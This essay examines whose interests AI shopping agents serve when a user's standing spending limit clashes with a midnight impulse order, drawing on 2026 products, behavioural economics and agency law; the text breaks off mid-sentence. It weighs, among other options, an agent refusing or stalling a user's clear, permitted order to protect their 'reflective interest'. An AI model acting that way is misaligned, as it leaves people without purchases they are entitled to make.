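# Whose interests AI shopping and negotiating agents should serve when a user's wants conflict

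## What does an AI shopping agent do, and who has a stake in its choices?

An AI shopping agent is a program that searches for goods or services on a person's behalf, compares them, sometimes bargains over the price, and places and pays for the order. Most run on the same large language models as chatbots. Genasci Smith, Wu and King explain in *Designing Loyalty* (2026), a Stanford University policy brief, that a chatbot returns text and waits for the next prompt, while an agent's user sets a goal and lets the software choose the actions. The principal, a term from law and economics, is the person for whom an agent acts. The provider is the company that builds or runs the agent and is responsible for it.

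The UK's Competition and Markets Authority surveyed these products in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), and the first risk it named was that an agent might not be a "faithful servant". It was thinking mainly of commercial steering, such as an agent tuned to close sales. A second problem would remain even if every provider were honest. Shoppers often want to buy something they earlier ruled out or would later regret buying, and an agent cannot follow both wishes.

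Suppose that in January a user tells an agent to keep clothing spending under $100 a month. This is a standing instruction, a rule the user sets once for later purchases. One midnight in March, the same user sees a $130 jacket beside a countdown timer and tells the agent to buy it before the timer runs out.

### One purchase from order to memory

The order is for this jacket, at this price, before the timer ends. The agent has to fill in routine details such as size, colour and delivery address, but it is harder to tell how the order bears on the January rule. The user may want to scrap the limit or make one exception to it, or may have forgotten it, and could type the same words in all three cases. The user has a stake in the agent's choice both as the person typing at midnight and as the person who will read the card statement in April. The provider is also involved, because someone has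 to decide in advance whether the agent acts on such an order or stops to ask. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe a spectrum from agents that pause before every action to agents that carry out whole tasks unsupervised, and they stress that an agent's place on it is a design choice.

The agent then searches for the item. Even when the user names a particular jacket, a competent agent would look for the same one at a lower price, but the marketplace can limit what it finds. Manic's *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It* (2026) reports that Walmart decides which of its products Meta's agent Muse can choose from, and that neither shoppers nor sellers can see how Walmart ranks that list. Other stores shut out outside agents. One large e-commerce site went to court over this and won a preliminary injunction. As National Law Review's *Agentic AI Commerce* (2026) summarises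 the decision, the user's permission did not entitle an agent to enter the user's password-protected account without the site's permission as well. So an agent's "best price" may be the best only among the shops that let it in. The technical protocols do not help with this. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that the common ones, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent, specify how agents connect to tools and to each other but create no obligation of loyalty to the user.

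Choosing means ranking the search results, and the seller's interest is most obvious at this step. The timer is meant to make the user decide before comparing. It may be genuine, or it may restart every night; the Competition and Markets Authority has acted against websites that made false urgency claims. An agent is better equipped to check than a tired person. Amazon's assistant, for example, can show a year of price history, as Blake reported in *Amazon Launches Alexa for Shopping in Canada* (2026), and that would usually reveal whether $130 is a bargain or the normal price.

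Most shops do not haggle over a jacket, but an agent can ask for a discount or a price match. In other markets, such as used goods, hotel rooms and repairs, it can bargain. To bargain, it needs a reservation price, the most that the buyer would pay. This buyer's reservation price could be either whatever remains of the $100 for March or the $130 of the midnight order.

Commitment is the stage when the agent places the order, which is then harder to undo. If the agent asks for approval first, the user can still catch mistakes. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) gives the example of a correct price for the wrong shoe size, where the total looks plausible. Payment then involves the card network and the fraud systems in front of it, whose operators want to stop thieves and limit disputes. Those systems can mistake a legitimate agent for a thief and decline the charge, as Pogorelec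 (2026) noted in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*. If the purchase has a time limit, a declined charge may mean the user misses it.

The agent also remembers the purchase. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe agents that check prices against what they have learned about a user's preferences and willingness to pay. After the March purchase, such an agent might infer that this user pays $130 for jackets, or exceeds their limits when facing a deadline, and search accordingly in April. It might just as easily record that the user returned the jacket. The user in April has a large stake in which inference the agent draws, but will probably never see it. The provider also has a stake in the agent's memory, because a user who can't take it elsewhere is less likely to leave.

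### Three answers

There are three plausible accounts of what the agent should do about the jacket.

The agent could carry out the stated want, because the money is the user's, the order is clear, and a tool that second-guesses clear orders is hard to rely on. Or it could protect the user's reflective interest, meaning what the user would choose, by their own standards, when calm, informed and not facing the temptation. On this view, the January limit is evidence of what the user really cares about, and the midnight order may be an impulse, a strong momentary want that the user's earlier or later judgment may reject. The agent might then remind the user of the limit, wait until morning, or refuse. On a third view, the agent should accept the user's wants and resist the seller's tactics. It would check whether the countdown is real, find out the usual price, look beyond the promoted listings,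 and then do as the user says.

For most purchases, it makes no difference which of the three accounts a provider adopts. Someone who has run out of printer paper wants it now, will still want it next month, and didn't need a seller to persuade them. Under all three accounts, the agent should get the right paper at a good price without fuss. This is one reason providers can advertise an agent as "working for you" without saying which account they mean.

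How these agents handle the jacket depends on the details. If the timer is fake and the jacket has cost $130 all year, an agent that only carries out orders buys it. An agent that resists the seller reports that there is no deadline, and the user may well go to bed without buying it. If the timer is genuine and the price really has fallen from $260, the agent that resists the seller also buys the jacket, because the seller has done nothing wrong. Only an agent that protects the user's reflective interest still hesitates, since the jacket breaks the January limit even if it is a bargain. If the jacket costs $90, the user has bought no other clothes in March, and the timer is fake, the purchase is within the limit, but an agent that resists the seller would still tell the user that the timer is fake.

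An agent that protects the reflective interest would expose it too, because being informed is part of what defines that interest. The second account therefore covers much of what the third does, as well as cases where nobody has misled anyone. This wider scope makes it both attractive and risky. The January limit is good evidence of the user's considered view, but it is not conclusive. If the user set it in a panic over the Christmas bills, and the old jacket fell apart last week, enforcing the limit would not protect them.

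### What the products could do in December 2026

How much of this is a problem today depends on what the available agents are allowed to do without asking the user. The products have changed quickly, and several launched in 2025 no longer exist in their original form.

Amazon's Alexa for Shopping has the widest reach of the shopping agents with published figures. It absorbed Buy for Me, a feature Amazon introduced in April 2025 to buy from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving the Amazon app. Genasci Smith and colleagues date the merger to May 2026. Amazon told investors that more than 400 million customers used Alexa for Shopping in the twelve months to October, which must include users of its predecessors because the name was only a few months old. Constantin (2026), in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse*, also reported Amazon's statement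 that American customers who use the assistant spend 50% more per order than those who do not. It is unclear from this figure whether the assistant makes people spend more or big spenders are more likely to use it, a difference that matters to anyone with a clothing budget. The assistant can fill a cart, buy household essentials, track prices, and pause or change recurring deliveries. A recurring delivery is a simple kind of purchase without fresh approval, because the customer agrees once and the parcels and charges continue until the customer stops them. The published accounts do not make clear what else Alexa will buy without asking.

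OpenAI has changed its approach to shopping more than once. It launched Instant Checkout, a way to buy inside ChatGPT, in autumn 2025, soon moved away from it, and by March 2026 was offering a redesigned tool for finding and comparing products, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). In September OpenAI released Dots, personal agents that take on continuing tasks, and on November 13 it brought back buying with ChatGPT Wallet, which lets a Dot pay. The wallet opened only to American subscribers on the Pro plan, while Dots reached the cheaper Plus plan worldwide on December 2. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* promises help "before you ask". In one of its examples, a Dot notices, without being asked, that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. It also checks the store's price-match policy unasked,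 but starts a refund request only after the user approves.

Meta launched Muse on September 8 as an agent that books, buys and negotiates. By early November it had more than 11 million users in the United States and Canada (Ingham, *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks*, 2026). Kitson (2026) wrote in *Meta's Muse will soon be able to complete purchases for users* that Muse would complete orders at Shopify stores "independently". The rules Meta published for Britain in November are tighter. GeekRadar reported that each purchase needs separate approval, even if the shopper has already connected the store and saved a card. Muse can, however, keep searching for days after the user closes the app, and a request to look out for a gift can outlast the conversation.

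Google's shopping tools are spread over several products, and shops set many of the terms. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that when a shopper picks a Walmart item inside Gemini, Google's assistant, Walmart's agent Sparky takes over the basket. The fashion group Tapestry, it reports, sells through Google's AI tools but does not let agents use its own checkout. It also found that 59.7% of the most recent AI-assisted purchases in the United States were still completed on Amazon's website. In November GeekRadar reported that Google Search could read the contents of a user's Google Wallet, though paying was still a separate step. It also reported that Google's telephone agent Duplex could follow a restaurant's counteroffer, using instructions the user approves before the call.

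These agents may watch, search, compare and propose without being asked, but at OpenAI and Meta, where the rules are clearest, the user still has to approve each payment. That probably suits most customers for now, since most say they do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money, as Sataua noted in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (2026). An approval screen protects the user against the agent's mistakes and against thieves. It does less to prevent an impulse purchase like the jacket, because it adds only a few seconds' pause and the user approving the payment at midnight has already decided to buy.

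### What a payment authorisation records

*OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) describes how ChatGPT Wallet handles a purchase. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then confirms with a check such as a face scan or a fingerprint. The confirmation creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy. The card network then issues a token, a stand-in card number with its own security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one. Muse can pay in a similar way through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe. One version of Link supplies a virtual card that works only for the approved purchase.

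Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published in September 2025, records a user's authorization in signed digital documents called mandates. A user who is present signs a mandate for a particular cart, including its items and price. A user who expects to be away can sign an "intent mandate" in advance, with conditions such as a price ceiling or a deadline, and the agent may then buy when an offer meets them. Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay, both announced in April 2025, link a token to an agent and to the permissions the user has given it.

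A record of this kind is useful when a customer later denies agreeing to a purchase, and National Law Review lists liability for unauthorised agent purchases among the open legal questions. For the jacket, the wallet's record would show one item, a total of $130 and a successful face scan, but not the January limit. That limit would be stored, if anywhere, in the agent's memory of an old conversation.

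OpenAI plans to build such limits into the authorisation itself. In its announcement, which Steele quotes in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026), OpenAI says that users will eventually "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" within spending limits, purchase categories or time periods that they approve in advance. A ceiling of $100 a month on clothes would fit that format, and the agent would not be allowed to buy a $130 jacket. But unless the wallet makes limits harder to lift than to set, the user could raise the ceiling with one more face scan at midnight while the timer is still running.

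## What is in a user's interest when the user wants conflicting things?

The same user set the $100 limit in January and would lift it at midnight in March. A provider that wants its agent to serve that user needs a reason to prefer one instruction to the other. Economists have a standard model of how such conflicts arise, but choosing between the instructions also requires an account of what a person's interest consists in, and economists and philosophers disagree about that.

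### Present bias and the $130 jacket

Present bias means giving extra weight to what happens now over everything that happens later. In a lecture, *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2010), the economist David Laibson asked his audience whether they would like a 15-minute massage now or a 20-minute massage in an hour. He then asked whether they would like 15 minutes in a week or 20 minutes in a week and an hour. Someone with present bias tends to choose the short massage today but the long one next week, although the extra wait is an hour in both cases.

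The model comes from Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997). At time t, a person values a plan at

u(t) + β × [δ·u(t+1) + δ²·u(t+2) + δ³·u(t+3) + …]

where u is how much the person enjoys each period. The factor δ, usually just under 1, is ordinary impatience, and it shrinks a payoff a little more with every period of delay. The factor β shrinks all later payoffs once and by the same proportion, whether they come next month or in ten years. If β equals 1, the person may be impatient but sticks to plans. If β is below 1, plans come apart. Seen from a distance, a trade-off between two future dates depends only on δ, because β multiplies both sides. When the nearer date arrives, β applies only to the later one. Laibson borrowed the formula from two economists who had used it to describe how one generation weighs its own welfare against that of its descendants. He treated a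 consumer in much the same way, as a series of selves who each control spending for one period and try to anticipate the next.

Suppose β is 0.7 and δ is 1, which leaves out ordinary impatience. Suppose also that getting the jacket gives the user $100 worth of enjoyment at once and that the $130 bill comes next month. At midnight the purchase is worth 100 − 0.7 × 130 = +9, so the user orders it. A week earlier, the enjoyment and the bill were both in the future, and the same purchase was worth 0.7 × (100 − 130) = −21. The jacket, the price and the user's tastes are the same on both dates, but by midnight the weight on the enjoyment has risen from 70% to 100%, while the weight on the bill is still 70%.

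With these numbers, the two judgments differ at any price between $100 and about $143. At $90 the user would approve of the purchase on both dates, and at $150 the user would refuse it on both. So even fairly strong present bias does not make every order questionable.

The example works only if the user enjoys the purchase immediately. A jacket bought online takes days to arrive, and most of its use comes over several winters. If all the enjoyment came later, β would reduce it along with the bill, and the user would turn the jacket down at midnight too. The model can explain an online impulse purchase only if the shopper gets something immediately, such as excitement at securing the jacket or relief at beating a countdown timer.

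### What an agent can infer from one order

A user with no present bias who values the jacket more, at $139, would send the same order word for word, because the purchase is worth 139 − 130 = +9 to them. So would a user with a β of 0.8 who values the jacket at $113, or one with a β of 0.9 who values it at $126. An agent can work out from the order only that the enjoyment exceeds β times the price, which isn't enough to determine both β and the value of the enjoyment. Economists call this an identification problem, and it matters here because the users need different things. For the user who values the jacket at $139, buying is right by any standard, and an agent that stalled until the sale ended would do harm.

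Knowing what the user would have said a week earlier would help distinguish the two cases, because the user without present bias would have said yes to the jacket and the user with a β of 0.7 would have said no. The January limit is only rough evidence of this earlier preference, since the user set it for clothes in general and had not seen this jacket. A user can also change their mind between the two dates for reasons other than present bias, such as a pay rise or a torn coat.

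Even if the agent could rule those out and establish that the user switched only because the moment of temptation had come, it would still lack a reason to follow one choice over the other. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) explain that some people would trust the earlier choice because the person made it before temptation could interfere with self-control. Others would trust the later one because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them and overthink it from a distance. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that no pattern of choices can settle which view is right.

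### What an agent learns from many orders

Studying a year of a user's purchases could help an agent serve the user better, but it could also mislead the agent. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips and hopes the host will take the bowl away. A kind host who concludes from the empty bowl that the guest loves chips will refill it.

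Kleinberg and colleagues model a social media platform that has no profit motive. It wants its users to be happy and judges this by how long they stay. Each user has a system 2, which thinks ahead and at some point has had enough, and a system 1, which reacts to whatever is on the screen. With probability p, an item appeals to system 1 and the user automatically goes on to the next item, whatever system 2 would prefer. If p were zero, longer sessions would mean happier users. Otherwise, once system 2 has had enough, the user sits through another p/(1 − p) items on average, which is one item if p is 0.5 and nine if p is 0.9. These items take up time and are worth nothing to system 2. A platform that raises p will see longer sessions and conclude that users are happier. Eventually system 2 foresees the wasted time and the user quits altogether, which is how Kleinberg and colleagues explain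 why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

A shopping agent that learns from completed purchases could mistake an impulsive midnight order for a sign of the user's taste. Even if Amazon's assistant does make its users spend more, it could be doing so by finding them things they like better or by making it easier to buy on impulse.

Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend ignoring behaviour. A sensible host keeps refilling the salad bowl, but works out which foods, like chips, guests eat more of than they want to. The host needs evidence other than how much people eat, though a small amount may be enough. In shopping, this evidence would include returns and people's answers when asked a month later whether they were glad they bought something.

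The model gives clear answers because it assumes which of a person's conflicting preferences count. Kleinberg and colleagues openly treat the preferences of system 2, the long-run self, as the person's actual preferences, and system 1 as an obstacle to them. This assumption is natural for chips, but whether it holds for shopping in general depends partly on how good people's long-run plans are.

### Do people choose better in advance?

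The largest study of timing is *I'll Have the Ice Cream Soon and the Vegetables Later* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2010), which analysed more than a million orders that customers of a North American online grocer placed in 2005 for delivery one to five days later. It compared orders by the same customer, so the results do not simply reflect people who plan ahead liking vegetables more. To classify the groceries, 154 people rated product categories by how far each was a "want" (an indulgence) and how far a "should" (something people buy because it is good for them).

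Customers spent about 2% less for each extra day between order and delivery, or roughly $2.70 on an average order of $155. For orders placed two to five days ahead, each extra day raised fresh food's share of the order by 0.24 percentage points, or 37 cents, and lowered the share of the ten most indulgent categories by 0.06 points, or 9 cents.

These shifts go in the direction present bias would suggest, but the changes in what people bought are very small. Next-day orders should have been the most indulgent, yet they contained about the same mix as orders for two days ahead. In a follow-up survey, people who imagined ordering for tomorrow had more particular meals in mind, which may have made them choose more sensibly. Milkman and colleagues caution that whatever leads people to plan ahead may itself lead them to eat better, and that people may spend less on distant orders because they do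 not yet know what they will need. The results also do not fit the simple version of Laibson's formula well. Groceries that arrive in two days and in five are both "later", so β should affect them equally. A gradual drift looks more like impatience that fades as the delay grows, a pattern for which β was always just a convenient approximation.

An agent could not tell from these averages whether buying a particular tub of ice cream was a mistake, but retailers could use them to sell more. Milkman and colleagues suggest that online shops might increase spending by persuading customers to order for sooner delivery.

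A person's state when choosing also affects what they choose. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick unhealthy snacks than those who chose just after lunch, even when the snacks would arrive at the same hour. Everyone chose a week ahead, so present bias cannot explain the difference. Tiredness at midnight might affect a shopper in a similar way. If so, changing the delivery date would do little, and postponing the decision until morning would help more.

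The evidence so far mildly favours the earlier, calmer choice, but gym contracts are a counterexample. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) tracked 7,752 members of three New England health clubs over three years, using billing and front-desk attendance records. Members who chose a flat monthly contract costing over $70 went 4.3 times a month on average, so they paid more than $17 a visit when a ten-visit pass would have cost $10 a visit. Over the whole membership, they paid about $600 more than they would have with passes. Members predicted that they would go 9.5 times a month but went 4.17 times on average.

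They were no better at predicting when they would leave. On average, 2.3 full months passed between a member's last visit and the cancellation. Members on monthly contracts paid extra to be able to cancel at any time, yet they were 17% more likely to stay enrolled beyond a year than members who had committed to a year at the start. Monthly contracts renewed automatically, while annual contracts expired unless the member renewed them.

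DellaVigna and Malmendier think overconfidence explains this best. People expected to have more self-control than they did, or to fit the gym in more easily. Pressure from sales staff could also explain most of the findings. Some people may have wanted a flat fee because it would push them to go, but that would not explain why they overestimated their visits by so much.

Here the calm decision made in advance was the mistake. An agent with a standing instruction to keep the gym membership going would be acting on a forecast that was wrong by half. The clothing limit could be the same kind of forecast. If the user has broken it every month since January and never regretted it, the limit is weak evidence of what that user wants in March. So an agent can't identify the user's reflective interest just by choosing the earliest instruction, or the one given during the day. It needs a reason to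 give one judgment more weight than another.

### Better off "as judged by themselves"

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein offered an influential account of what is in a person's interest in *Nudge* (2008), which popularised the idea of steering people towards better choices without forbidding any. As Infante and colleagues quote them, they wanted to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". They regarded a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. An agent that protects the user's reflective interest relies on this account or something close to it. In the jacket example, complete self-control means setting β to 1, and the purchase then leaves the user $30 worse off.

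Thaler and Sunstein answer the charge of paternalism by arguing that influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria director has to put some food at the front of the counter, and customers take more of whatever is there. If their preferences shift with the layout, the director cannot avoid influencing them by giving them what they would have chosen anyway. A shopping agent also has to list something first. This is a good argument that an agent cannot be perfectly neutral, but it does not show that anyone can find out what customers would choose under ideal conditions, or that there is an answer.

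Infante and colleagues doubt that people have a consistent set of true preferences behind their conflicting choices. They cite an experiment in which people who had been given a coffee mug asked a median price of $7.12 to sell it, while people choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at only $3.12. Owning a mug is hardly a good reason to value it twice as highly, so something looks irrational, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

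Infante and colleagues then apply Thaler and Sunstein's test to an imaginary customer, Joe, who takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. SuperReasoner has Joe's tastes and feelings, together with perfect information, intelligence, memory and self-control. He knows how good the cake will taste and what the fruit would do for his health, but these facts may not lead him to rank one above the other. If they don't, he can follow his inclination to take whatever is at the front without making any error of reasoning. In that case, removing all of Joe's mistakes does not produce the stable preference that the director was supposed to look for. Infante and colleagues think economists assume otherwise because they picture a perfectly rational agent trapped inside each person's faulty psychology. Psychologists have found no such agent. Nor has anyone shown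 that the slow, deliberate side of the mind produces consistent preferences by itself.

One reply, in *The econ within or the econ above*, distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. Economists could then define a person's corrected preferences by what would make the person's own attitudes coherent, without supposing that an inner agent does the correcting. This makes the idea less mysterious, but the difficulty with the jacket remains, because the user could restore coherence by giving up either the jacket or the limit.

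A more practical reply is that an agent often has better evidence than a cafeteria director. The user gave the agent a clothing limit, whereas Joe has never told anyone how he wants the counter arranged. The agent can take that limit seriously without reconstructing the preferences of an imaginary being. Infante and colleagues also accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more for electricity when another supplier offers the same product for less. Their objection is therefore strongest where the user is informed and has never expressed a view, and much weaker where the user is misinformed or has set a rule.

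They suggest that people who know their choices vary with the context might still want those who act for them to respect those choices. This is probably the best reason for an agent to carry out the stated want. It does not require the midnight user to be wise, and the provider does not have to guess at a truer self. But the user also chose the January limit, so anyone who defends obedience on these grounds needs a further rule that the latest instruction replaces earlier ones. Most people accept such a rule in daily life, because otherwise they could never change their minds, but it does not follow from respect for choices alone.

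### Following only the choices that agree

Bernheim and Rangel try to judge people's interests by their choices while allowing for those choices to be inconsistent. They describe each decision by the options on offer and by its "ancillary conditions", which are features of the situation, such as the time of day or the order of a list, that may affect the choice but are not part of what the person gets. In their terms, a person unambiguously chooses one option over another if they never choose the second when the first is available. An outcome can be improved only if the person unambiguously chooses some alternative over it.

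An adviser who follows this criterion cannot make a series of improvements and end up back at the start. The criterion also never overrules a choice made under conditions that count. Bernheim and Rangel prove that it settles the most comparisons of any criterion that never overrules such choices.

This account settles comparisons about price, among others. If two shops sell the same jacket on the same terms for $110 and $130, the user would pick the cheaper one at any hour, and the agent can act on that. But a user with present bias buys the $130 jacket at midnight and would have rejected it a week earlier, so neither buying nor refusing is the user's unambiguous choice. On this account, there is no fact about which is better for the user.

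This often happens with present bias. Bernheim and Rangel show that one spending plan beats another only if it wins even when its payoffs are multiplied by β again for each period of delay, while its rival's later payoffs are multiplied by β only once. If the periods are days and β is 0.95, a payoff two months away in the first plan keeps less than a twentieth of its value. The criterion may help with a task that someone keeps putting off until tomorrow, but it offers little guidance on saving for retirement.

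Infante and colleagues call the criterion "rather unhelpful" for this reason, and they class it with theories that look for a purified preference. The philosopher Johanna Thoma defends the criterion in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2021). She agrees that the idea of hidden, consistent preferences is hard to defend. If these preferences are real states of mind, it is hard to believe that everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against a complete ranking already in their head. If they are only what the person would want under ideal conditions, they may have nothing to do with what that person cares about now. For example, someone who already knew everything in print might not want to read, but that doesn't give a person who lacks this knowledge a reason to stop reading.

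In Thoma's view, Bernheim and Rangel need neither kind of hidden preference. A customer who never takes liquorice, wherever it is on the counter, clearly prefers other things. But if a customer switches between chocolate and bananas when they change places, an economist who wants to avoid paternalism should leave open which one she prefers. Thoma also thinks some choices should not count. For example, a vegetarian with a sweet tooth passes over a mince pie because she mistakenly believes it contains meat, and takes a sweet she likes less. Her mistake makes the choice a poor guide to what she wants, and we can see this without a theory of her true self.

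This account can justify an agent that accepts the user's wants but resists the seller's tactics. An order placed because of a fake countdown is like the vegetarian's choice, because both rest on a false belief. The agent can hold the order until the user knows the truth, then follow the user's decision. If the countdown is real, the criterion gives no reason to discard either want, so it favors neither buying nor refusing. The agent can then act only by adopting a separate rule that the latest instruction wins.

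The account's modesty depends on which reasons it accepts for discarding choices. If tiredness or the pressure of a real deadline counts, the midnight order is discarded too, and the agent is in effect protecting the user's reflective interest. Bernheim and Rangel ask economists to state such exclusions openly and, where possible, justify them by objective criteria. A false statement by the seller is a good candidate for a reason to discard a choice, because it can be checked. It is harder to say how tired a user must be before a choice should be discarded.

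### Wanting to want the jacket

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt drew a different distinction in 1971, between people's desires and their desires about which of those should move them to act. His best-known example is an addict who craves a drug but wants the craving not to determine what they do. Frankfurt was writing about free will and what makes someone a person, not about welfare, but the distinction applies here too. The user plainly wants the jacket, but we can still ask whether they want that desire to decide what happens.

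On Frankfurt's account, a user's reflective interest depends on which desire they stand behind, not on when they had it. Two users could give the same two instructions in the same order but stand behind different ones. One may hate being someone who buys clothes at midnight. The other may have set the limit out of a lifelong stinginess that they are trying to overcome, and be pleased to find themselves wanting a good jacket. Much of what Infante and colleagues say does not count against this account, since a user can have a view about one craving without consistently ranking everything in the shop.

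A few years later, Gary Watson objected that a desire about a desire is still a desire, so it is unclear why it should have more authority than the one it is about. Someone might have bad reasons for wanting to be rid of a desire, or might have a third desire about the second. Frankfurt replied that the series stops when a person identifies decisively with one desire and sees no need to question it further. That is a reasonable description of someone who has made up their mind, but it is less useful for people who are still divided, and they are the ones whose instructions conflict.

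Frankfurt's distinction at least suggests what would count as good evidence. A spending limit could be a forecast, a hope or a reaction to one bad month. But if the user says, "Don't let me buy clothes late at night, I always regret it," the instruction is about the impulse itself, and the reason given applies to this order. The agent would then have much better grounds for hesitating over the jacket than the $100 limit alone provides. It is a separate question whether the agent should go further and treat those words as a commitment device, an arrangement by which people restrict their own later choices.

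### Preferences that form in use

All of these accounts treat the user's wants as already formed when the agent starts work. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that this is a mistake. They draw on decades of psychology and economics to describe preferences as layered, from momentary wants through goals and a sense of identity to general values. Preferences change at every layer, partly because of the tools people use and the questions others ask them. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, so it doesn't measure how much a shopping agent changes people's tastes. But the psychology behind it is well established, and the coffee mugs are one example.

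If Kanwal and Tran are right, asking the user is not a neutral way to settle the conflict. "This would break your clothing limit. Continue?" presents buying the jacket as a lapse, while "Would you like to make an exception this month?" presents it as a small treat. Some users would answer the two questions differently, and the agent or its designer has to choose a wording.

The slower effects may matter more. Suppose the agent concludes from the March order that this user likes $130 jackets, and shows the user more of them through the spring. By the following January these prices look normal, and the user sets a new limit of $200. No seller has lied, and the user is well informed, faces no temptation and stands behind the new limit. The agent would have reason to accept it under Thaler and Sunstein's test, Bernheim and Rangel's criterion and Frankfurt's idea of identification, even though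 the agent helped to bring it about.

Kanwal and Tran would judge an AI system by its influence on how people's preferences develop, and they want people to endorse the result on reflection. But people can sincerely endorse tastes that a system has given them, so their endorsement is weak evidence that the process was good. It would help to compare the new preferences with what the user wanted before the agent began making suggestions. That is a reason for an agent to keep the old $100 limit visible to the user even after the user has replaced it.

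## Does the law make an agent obey the user or protect the user?

People have long hired human agents to buy, sell and pay for them, so courts have had to decide what an agent owes a client whose instructions are bad for the client. In the United States, the standard guide is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the case law by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and law professors. Under the Restatement, an agent is a fiduciary, someone entrusted with power over another person's affairs and therefore legally bound to be loyal to that person. In practice, the rules put more weight on obedience than the word "fiduciary" suggests.

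### What a human shopping assistant would owe

Suppose the user with the $100 clothing limit employs a human assistant. Section 8.01 of the Restatement requires the assistant to act loyally for the user's benefit in everything connected with the job. The detailed rules under this duty mostly concern the assistant's own gain. The assistant may not take a secret commission from the shop, sell the user one of the assistant's own jackets without saying so, or exploit knowledge of the user's finances. Section 8.08 also requires the care, competence and diligence that agents normally show in similar circumstances. Even a loyal assistant may breach that duty by paying $130 for a jacket when the shop next door charges $110 for it.

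Under the duty of obedience in section 8.09, the assistant must act only within the authority the user has given and must follow all lawful instructions, including an unwise order for a jacket at midnight. But section 8.11 also requires the assistant to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the user would want to know or that matter to the job. Under both duties, if the assistant knows that the order breaks the January limit or that the countdown restarts every night, it should tell the user, and then buy the jacket if the user still wants it.

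The January limit is also an instruction, and it restricts what the assistant may do until midnight. An assistant who bought the jacket unasked in February would have exceeded their authority, even at half price. The user may have widened that authority by ordering the jacket. Under section 2.02, this depends on how the assistant reasonably understands the user's wishes when acting, given the context and the assistant's duty to the user. A clear new order normally replaces an old one. If the assistant cannot tell whether the user remembers the limit, it is reasonable to ask.

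The rule that a new order replaces an old one rests on the user's control over the assistant, not on an assumption that people judge best at the last minute. According to the Restatement's commentary, the power to give new instructions along the way is one thing that distinguishes a principal from someone who merely buys a service.

For the same reason, agency law is a poor basis for a commitment device. Under section 3.10, principals can withdraw an agent's authority at any time, even if they promised not to. If the user had told the assistant in January, "Block me if I try to buy clothes at night," the user could cancel that power at midnight. Powers given as security, such as a lender's power to sell collateral, are an exception, but the exception protects the lender rather than the person who granted the power. The assistant could resign, but the user could still buy the jacket without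 its help.

Section 8.06 allows the assistant to take a commission from the shop if the user consents to the conflict of interest. The assistant must act in good faith, disclose the facts that would affect the user's judgment, and deal fairly. The consent must cover a particular transaction, or a specified type of transaction that the parties could expect in the ordinary course of the job. A line in a long set of terms saying that the company "may receive compensation from partners" would probably not be enough. The assistant needs no such consent to carry out a merely foolish order if it gains nothing by doing so, because it then has no conflict of interest.

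### Clients who insisted

The best-known American case about a client's ruinous orders is *de Kwiatkowski v. Bear, Stearns & Co.*, which a federal appeals court in New York decided in 2002. Henryk de Kwiatkowski, who had made a fortune trading aircraft, used currency futures to bet that the US dollar would rise. At one point he held about 30% of all open contracts in some currencies on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. He made more than $200 million in the first weeks, then lost as much as $112 million in a single day, and ended up losing $215 million overall. He sued his broker, Bear Stearns, partly for failing to warn him about the risks of such large positions, and a jury awarded him $111.5 million for negligence.

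The appeals court overturned the award. De Kwiatkowski's account was nondiscretionary, so he made every trading decision and the broker carried it out. The court held that a broker's duties to such a client ordinarily apply only to individual transactions. The broker must execute each order properly and be honest about it, but need not watch the account or volunteer warnings between trades. Bear Stearns had sometimes given de Kwiatkowski advice, but the court held that this did not create a continuing duty to advise him.

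The court accepted that a broker may owe more if the client has impaired faculties, has an unusually close relationship with the broker, or is so inexperienced that the broker in effect controls the account. Brokers who choose the trades themselves also owe continuing duties. If courts treated shopping agents the same way, an agent's duty to protect the user would grow with the discretion the user gives it. An agent would owe more when choosing a household's weekly groceries than when ordering a particular jacket the user requested, even if it did both on the same day.

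*Philipp v Barclays Bank* arose after fraudsters posing as investigators persuaded Fiona Philipp to move £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates in 2018. She gave the instructions herself and confirmed them when the bank checked. Philipp argued that Barclays should have noticed the signs of fraud and held the payments. The Court of Appeal thought that a bank might owe such a duty, but in 2023 the UK Supreme Court unanimously disagreed.

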